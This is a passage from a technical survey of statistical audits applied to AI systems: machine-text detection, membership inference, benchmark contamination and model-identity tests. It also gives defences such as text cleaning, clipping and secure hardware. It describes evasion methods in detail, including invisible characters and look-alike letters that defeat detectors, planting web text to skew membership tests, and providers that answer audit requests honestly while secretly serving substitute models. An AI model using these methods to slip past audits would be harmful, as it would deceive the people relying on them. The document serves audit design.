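| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the auditor knows exactly how clean items score on average. With 1,319 clean items for comparison, the threshold for GSM8K rises from 23% to 32%. With only 250 clean items, it could not fall below 52% no matter how many suspect items the auditor tested.

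The formula also failed in Shihab and colleagues' own tests with small samples. They trained small models on half of a text collection and tried to detect 20% exposure. Nine combinations of model and text passed their checks for a fair comparison. Because the signal was strong, only 14 to 72 items were needed for 80% power according to the formula, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. The likely reasons are that averages of so few scores don't follow a normal curve and that the permutation test is conservative, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

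In a separate experiment with a weaker signal, the formula estimated that 208 to 371 items were needed, and the audits reached 80% power at 256 to 512. An estimate of 6,900 items should be less affected by small-sample problems, but auditors should still treat it as a rough minimum.

Simulating the actual test on known clean and seen items worked better. In eight of the nine cases, the simulation produced a sample size that gave between 79% and 92% power. In the ninth, it produced none because it found no sample size that was large enough. The formula had given a sample size of 22 items for that case, which resulted in 1% power.

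Efficacy also depends on the form in which the items appeared in the training data. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each question and answer, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Exact copies shifted the average score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with scrambled word order by 0.44. Training on answers alone had no measurable effect. By the formula, detecting the paraphrases would take about twice as many items as detecting the exact copies.

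All of this assumes that training on some items doesn't change the scores of the others. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training raised the other items' scores too, so an auditor needs comparison items that the model wasn't trained on but whose scores were raised in the same way.

### From error rates to correct flags

A person accused by an audit will want to know how likely the accusation is to be right. That depends on the base rate, the share of guilty cases among those tested, as well as on the false positive rate. With base rate $\pi$, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is:

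$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{power}}{\pi \cdot \text{power} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 texts, of which 20 are machine-written, with a detector that has 50% power and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 10 of the 20 machine texts and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human ones, so about half of its flags are wrong. If 500 of the texts were machine-written, about 2% of its flags would be wrong.

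Even a detector with high power can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if machine-written texts are rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only 16% of its flags are correct. A displayed result of "98% AI-generated" doesn't necessarily take the rarity of machine texts into account. The number could be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Even if it is a probability, it depends on how common machine texts were in the collection the developer used to calibrate it.

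A lower false positive rate helps, but auditors who rely on stand-ins can't easily verify a very low one. A detector that makes no mistakes on $n$ human texts has a false positive rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of 0.01%, auditors would need about 30,000 human texts that resemble the texts under audit, with no false alarms. A random shuffle can support a rate of 10⁻⁸ without any human texts. At that level, a false accusation is more likely to come from a programming error or a mislabeled file than from chance.

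Base rates matter for membership inference too, because most candidate documents were usually not in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested LiRA with 256 models per experiment. The models were image and purchase-record classifiers, so the figures do not carry over directly to language models. Earlier evaluations had usually set the cut-off using the audited model's own labeled training data, which a real auditor doesn't have. With the cut-off set that way and a target false positive rate of 0.001%, every flag was correct.

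The researchers then set the cut-off using only the other models. The table shows LiRA's average precision on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at three base rates.

| Training method | Power | 1% members | 10% members | 50% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 3.99% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| With measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 0.08% | 49% | 71% | 91% |

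Precision stayed high for the original models, whose average loss was 71 times as high on unseen images as on training images. For the better-trained models, that ratio was below 2. The cut-off also transferred badly between models. For models trained with measures against overfitting, the actual false positive rate averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the target, and varied widely from model to model. An auditor who quoted the target rate would have badly understated the risk of a false accusation.

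The flagged images also changed from run to run. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds, LiRA identified 4,833 of the 50,000 images as members in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images by score was more stable. Two runs shared an average of 330 of their 500 highest-scoring images. The ranking can therefore help a developer find the records most at risk of exposure, but whether a record crosses a strict cut-off depends heavily on chance in one training run.

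## What can a party with an interest in the verdict do to the score?

The error rates in the previous section are for cases where nobody is trying to influence the result. But an audit can affect someone's grades, reputation or income, and the people affected can often change what the auditor measures.

The four audits share several weaknesses. The reference model is often public, so the audited party can compute the same score as the auditor and see whether it would pass. The verdict usually depends on whether one number crosses a cut-off, so a small change can flip it for a party close to the cut-off. The audited party may also choose what the auditor sees. A writer decides which version of a text to submit, and a provider decides which model answers a request and which probabilities to return. Finally, the reference model may have trained on the same data as the audited model. This can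 happen without dishonesty, but it helps a developer accused of training on a book, because if both models trained on the book, subtracting the reference model's score removes the evidence.

### Who gains from a wrong verdict

| Audit | Who gains from a missed case | Who gains from a false accusation | Exposed assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-text detection | A writer who passes off machine text as their own | Someone who wants to discredit a writer | The text arrives as its author or generator produced it |
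| Membership inference | A developer accused of copying | An author or publisher seeking damages | Nobody planted text in the training data, and the returned probabilities are genuine |
| Benchmark contamination | A developer with an inflated score | A competing developer | The comparison items are fair, and later training has not weakened the trace |
| Model-identity test | A provider that saves money with a cheaper model | A competing provider, or a customer who wants a refund | The provider treats audit requests like any others |

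An honest party can fail an audit if its accuser chooses the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests to several services with random sampling turned off, and compared the outputs with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A competitor who insisted on exact matches could accuse all of these services.

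Strangers can also manipulate membership tests, because they can write part of the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who can place text on the web can cause false positives or false negatives, and that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to such interference. An author with a grievance could use a false positive to sue a developer that had never used the book.

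### Edited text, before and after cleaning

Cui and colleagues tested Binoculars on web posts and measured its recall for each kind of edit. The table gives results for the Falcon-7B pair, with the cut-off set for 0.1% false positives.

| Machine text | Recall | Recall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Invisible characters | 2.0% | 62.0% |
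| Paraphrased | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Synonyms swapped | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Each row covers only about 50 texts, so the figures are rough. Look-alike letters and invisible characters don't change what a reader sees, but they make the tokenizer break words into fragments that the scoring models rate as unlikely. The average Binoculars score rose to 0.93 and 0.85, above the cut-off of about 0.80. Cleaning restored most of the recall and added no false positives. Binoculars flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both before and after.

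Cleaning also protects human writers, who can accidentally copy invisible characters along with text from a web page. When Cui and colleagues added such characters to 1,000 human texts, the upper confidence limit on Binoculars' false positive rate was above 1% without cleaning.

Paraphrases and synonyms consist of ordinary characters, so there is nothing to clean. NormDetect, which adds a small trained classifier to the cleaned score, raised recall on paraphrased text to 56.8%.

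Clipping, another repair, limits how strongly any one token can count as evidence of human writing. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) replaced about 20% of each machine text with human passages and measured recall at a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Score | Unedited | 20% replaced | 20% replaced, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
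| Binoculars | 92.0% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
| Surprisal minus entropy | 91.6% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Log-likelihood | 62.6% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Mean rank | 70.7% | 0.1% | 21.5% |

Mean rank is affected most because a single token ranked 20,000th can outweigh hundreds of tokens in the top 10. Clipping lowered recall on unedited text by about 3 to 5 points for five of the seven scores in the study. Its benefit also depends on the kind of edit. It did not help Binoculars on paraphrased texts from RAID. In Cui and colleagues' test, clipping the score of cleaned text raised recall by only 2.7 points with the Falcon pair and not at all with the Gemma-4-12B pair.

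Li and colleagues also prove when editing makes detection impossible. Their proof assumes that each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. Write $p_1(x \mid s)$ for the model's probability of token $x$ in context $s$, and $p_0(x \mid s)$ for a human writer's. If edits replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens, the result can have exactly the writer's distribution whenever $(1-\varepsilon)\,p_1(x \mid s) \le p_0(x \mid s)$ for every token and context. The smallest share that makes this possible for some human writer is:

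$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \max_{p_0} \min_{x,\,s} \frac{p_0(x \mid s)}{p_1(x \mid s)}$$

In the three-token example, the model produces $a$ with probability 0.7 and people use it with probability 0.5, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 29%. If someone edits more than that share of the model's text, no detector can reliably tell it from human writing, however long the text is. Below that share, there is a test whose error rates approach zero as the text gets longer, but the auditor has to know how people write and how much of the text someone has edited.

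### Opposite tails

Edits that help a text pass a detector can make it fail an identity test. In the three-token example, editing the predictable text into the surprising one would raise z from −3.2 to +3.7. A detector would then classify the text as human, but an identity test of the same model would classify it as foreign. A dishonest provider wants lower scores. If the substitute's responses are more predictable, fewer of them exceed the limit of 3, but a detector is more likely to classify them as machine-written and a membership test is more likely to classify them as training data.

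This conflict seldom protects anyone, because the two audits usually apply to different parties. A teacher reading a student's edited essay has no reason to check whether an AI company is serving the right model, and a provider's customers already know that a machine wrote the text. An identity auditor also collects responses straight from the service, before any user can edit them. The conflict matters only to a party subject to both audits, such as a service that claims to run a named open-weight model and also rewrites its output to pass detectors.

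Flagging unusually high scores as well can't solve the problem, because the edited texts in Cui and colleagues' test averaged 0.93 and 0.85, below the score of about 1 that Hans and colleagues measured for human writing. Only cruder tampering that produces nearly random strings would stand out.

The two audits can also need opposite repairs. Clipping limits the influence of very improbable tokens, which are the main evidence in an identity test. When *API-TAIL* ignored tokens outside the most probable 95% at each position, its power fell by 0.30 to 0.83 in three of four settings. This is only a rough guide to the effect of clipping, because the change also rescaled the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

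### A provider that substitutes only some answers

Cai and colleagues measured how much power the MMD test loses when a provider substitutes only some answers, using mixtures of responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the responses, power fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false positive rate. *API-TAIL* does better against clearly different models, although its power against the previous Qwen release was only 9% on short responses when 5% of them were substituted.

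Sending more requests restores power, but the number required depends on how distinctive the substitute is. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an audit called IRIS, which asks a service for random digits or strings because each model's "random" output has characteristic biases. A response that would be very unusual for the claimed model is a tell. Suppose a provider sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to a substitute, and a share $q$ of the substitute's responses are tells. If the claimed model almost never produces tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one with probability $1-\delta$ is:

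$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs 34 requests when the substitute answers 10% of them and 333 when it answers 1%. If the substitute rarely produces a distinctive response, the number of requests needed can grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead, so going from 10% to 1% multiplies it by 100.

Tests on 17 models used 80 requests to detect 30% substitution, with an average power of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of claimed model and substitute. They exclude the other 54 pairs because the two models in each were too similar, and many were close relatives. This is a serious gap because a smaller relative of the claimed model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants a cheap substitute.

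Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that recognizes an audit could return genuine log probabilities only for the audit's requests, or stop returning them altogether. Several companies restricted an interface feature after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full token probabilities. A dishonest provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a poor benchmark result on its sampling settings.

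### Private references and unlike scores

A private reference model stops the audited party from computing the exact score in advance. But it probably has limited benefit in machine-text detection, because scores carry over from one model to another. Detectors rely on this when they use a small open model to score text from ChatGPT. For the same reason, an edit that raises surprisal under a public model will often raise it under a private one. Secrecy also prevents an accused writer from checking the result.

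It may be better to prepare several references, draw one at random before scoring, and disclose it with the verdict. The writer then can't tailor a text to one known score, and the auditor can't pick the reference that gives the preferred answer. Each reference has to pass the usual checks first, or the draw could select a pair as weak as Gemma-4-12B was on RAID. In an identity test, the reference has to be the claimed model, so the auditor can keep only the prompts private. Varying the reference doesn't help a membership audit if all the candidate references were trained on the same web pages.

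Several scores are harder to satisfy than one, provided they measure different things. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT give nearly the same results when they use the same pair of models, so running both adds little. A likelihood score and a trained classifier are less alike. On cleaned text, NormDetect's combination flagged 36 machine texts that Binoculars missed, and missed 6 that Binoculars caught. If the auditor flags a text when either score is suspicious, escape becomes harder but false accusations become more likely. Requiring both scores to be suspicious has the reverse effect.

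Combining detectors does not guarantee that one will succeed where another fails. The trained language-model classifiers that Baidya and colleagues tested had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on familiar data, but all did worse on a different collection, and no type of detector was reliable across both generators and subjects. Developers can also train a generator against detectors, which can let it evade several at once.

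### Ordinary-looking queries

An identity auditor can make selective honesty harder by sending requests that resemble normal use, as Zhu and colleagues do. An *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in service charges, so a customer can afford to repeat it without warning. A customer could also score responses from its own everyday use, so that the provider has no special requests to recognize. The limit on outliers would then need recalibrating for those prompts.

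Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could still predict which requests are likely to produce revealing responses and handle those honestly. Random digits and strings are easier to recognize than everyday questions, so IRIS gives up some protection against this in return for more distinctive responses.

### Secure hardware and proofs of computation

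With secure hardware, there is no need to infer a model's identity from its text. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can give customers cryptographic evidence of which software and weights it is using. Cai and colleagues measured the performance overhead of this approach by serving Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Requests at once | Loss of throughput | Increase in time to first token |
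|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9% |
| 64 | 3% | 16% |

A busy service would lose little capacity. Adoption is the larger obstacle, since the provider has to install suitable hardware and agree to supply the evidence. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and need a reliable fingerprint of the correct weights. Anyone can compute that fingerprint for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model can verify only that the weights match the ones the company registered.

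Verifiable computation offers a similar guarantee through mathematical proofs, but proving every answer from a large model takes a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a random sample of requests. Its test flags at least 1.3% of requests answered by a quantized copy of the model and more than 40% of those answered by a different model, with a false positive rate below 0.001% per request. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and the provider uses a quantized copy for a tenth of them. The test would flag about four requests a day, compared with fewer than one a month if the provider made no substitutions. But the false positive rate is an indirect estimate. The experiments produced no false alarms but covered only thousands of requests, and confirming the rate directly would take about 300,000 requests without a false alarm.

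Neither method can show who wrote an essay. They could show that a model comes from a particular training run, but only if the developer had used them during training.

### Documented data provenance

A record of the training data is the most direct evidence of membership or contamination, but it is weak evidence if the developer produces it after an accusation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that a developer can construct a false training log that omits a disputed example. A third party can replay the log and arrive at almost the same model. Kong et al. produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed on unusual examples, and these results for small image models may not carry over to large language models.

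The developer can make its record of the training data more credible by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset with a third party before training. It can't then change the record without being detected. But the deposit doesn't prove that the record was complete, so an auditor would still need access to the training process or some evidence from the model itself.

Accusers also need dated records. The hidden random string that Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) recommend loses its guarantee if a publisher can choose the string after seeing each candidate's probability under the model, or can plant many strings and report only the best result. The publisher should therefore register each string and the planned test before the model is trained.
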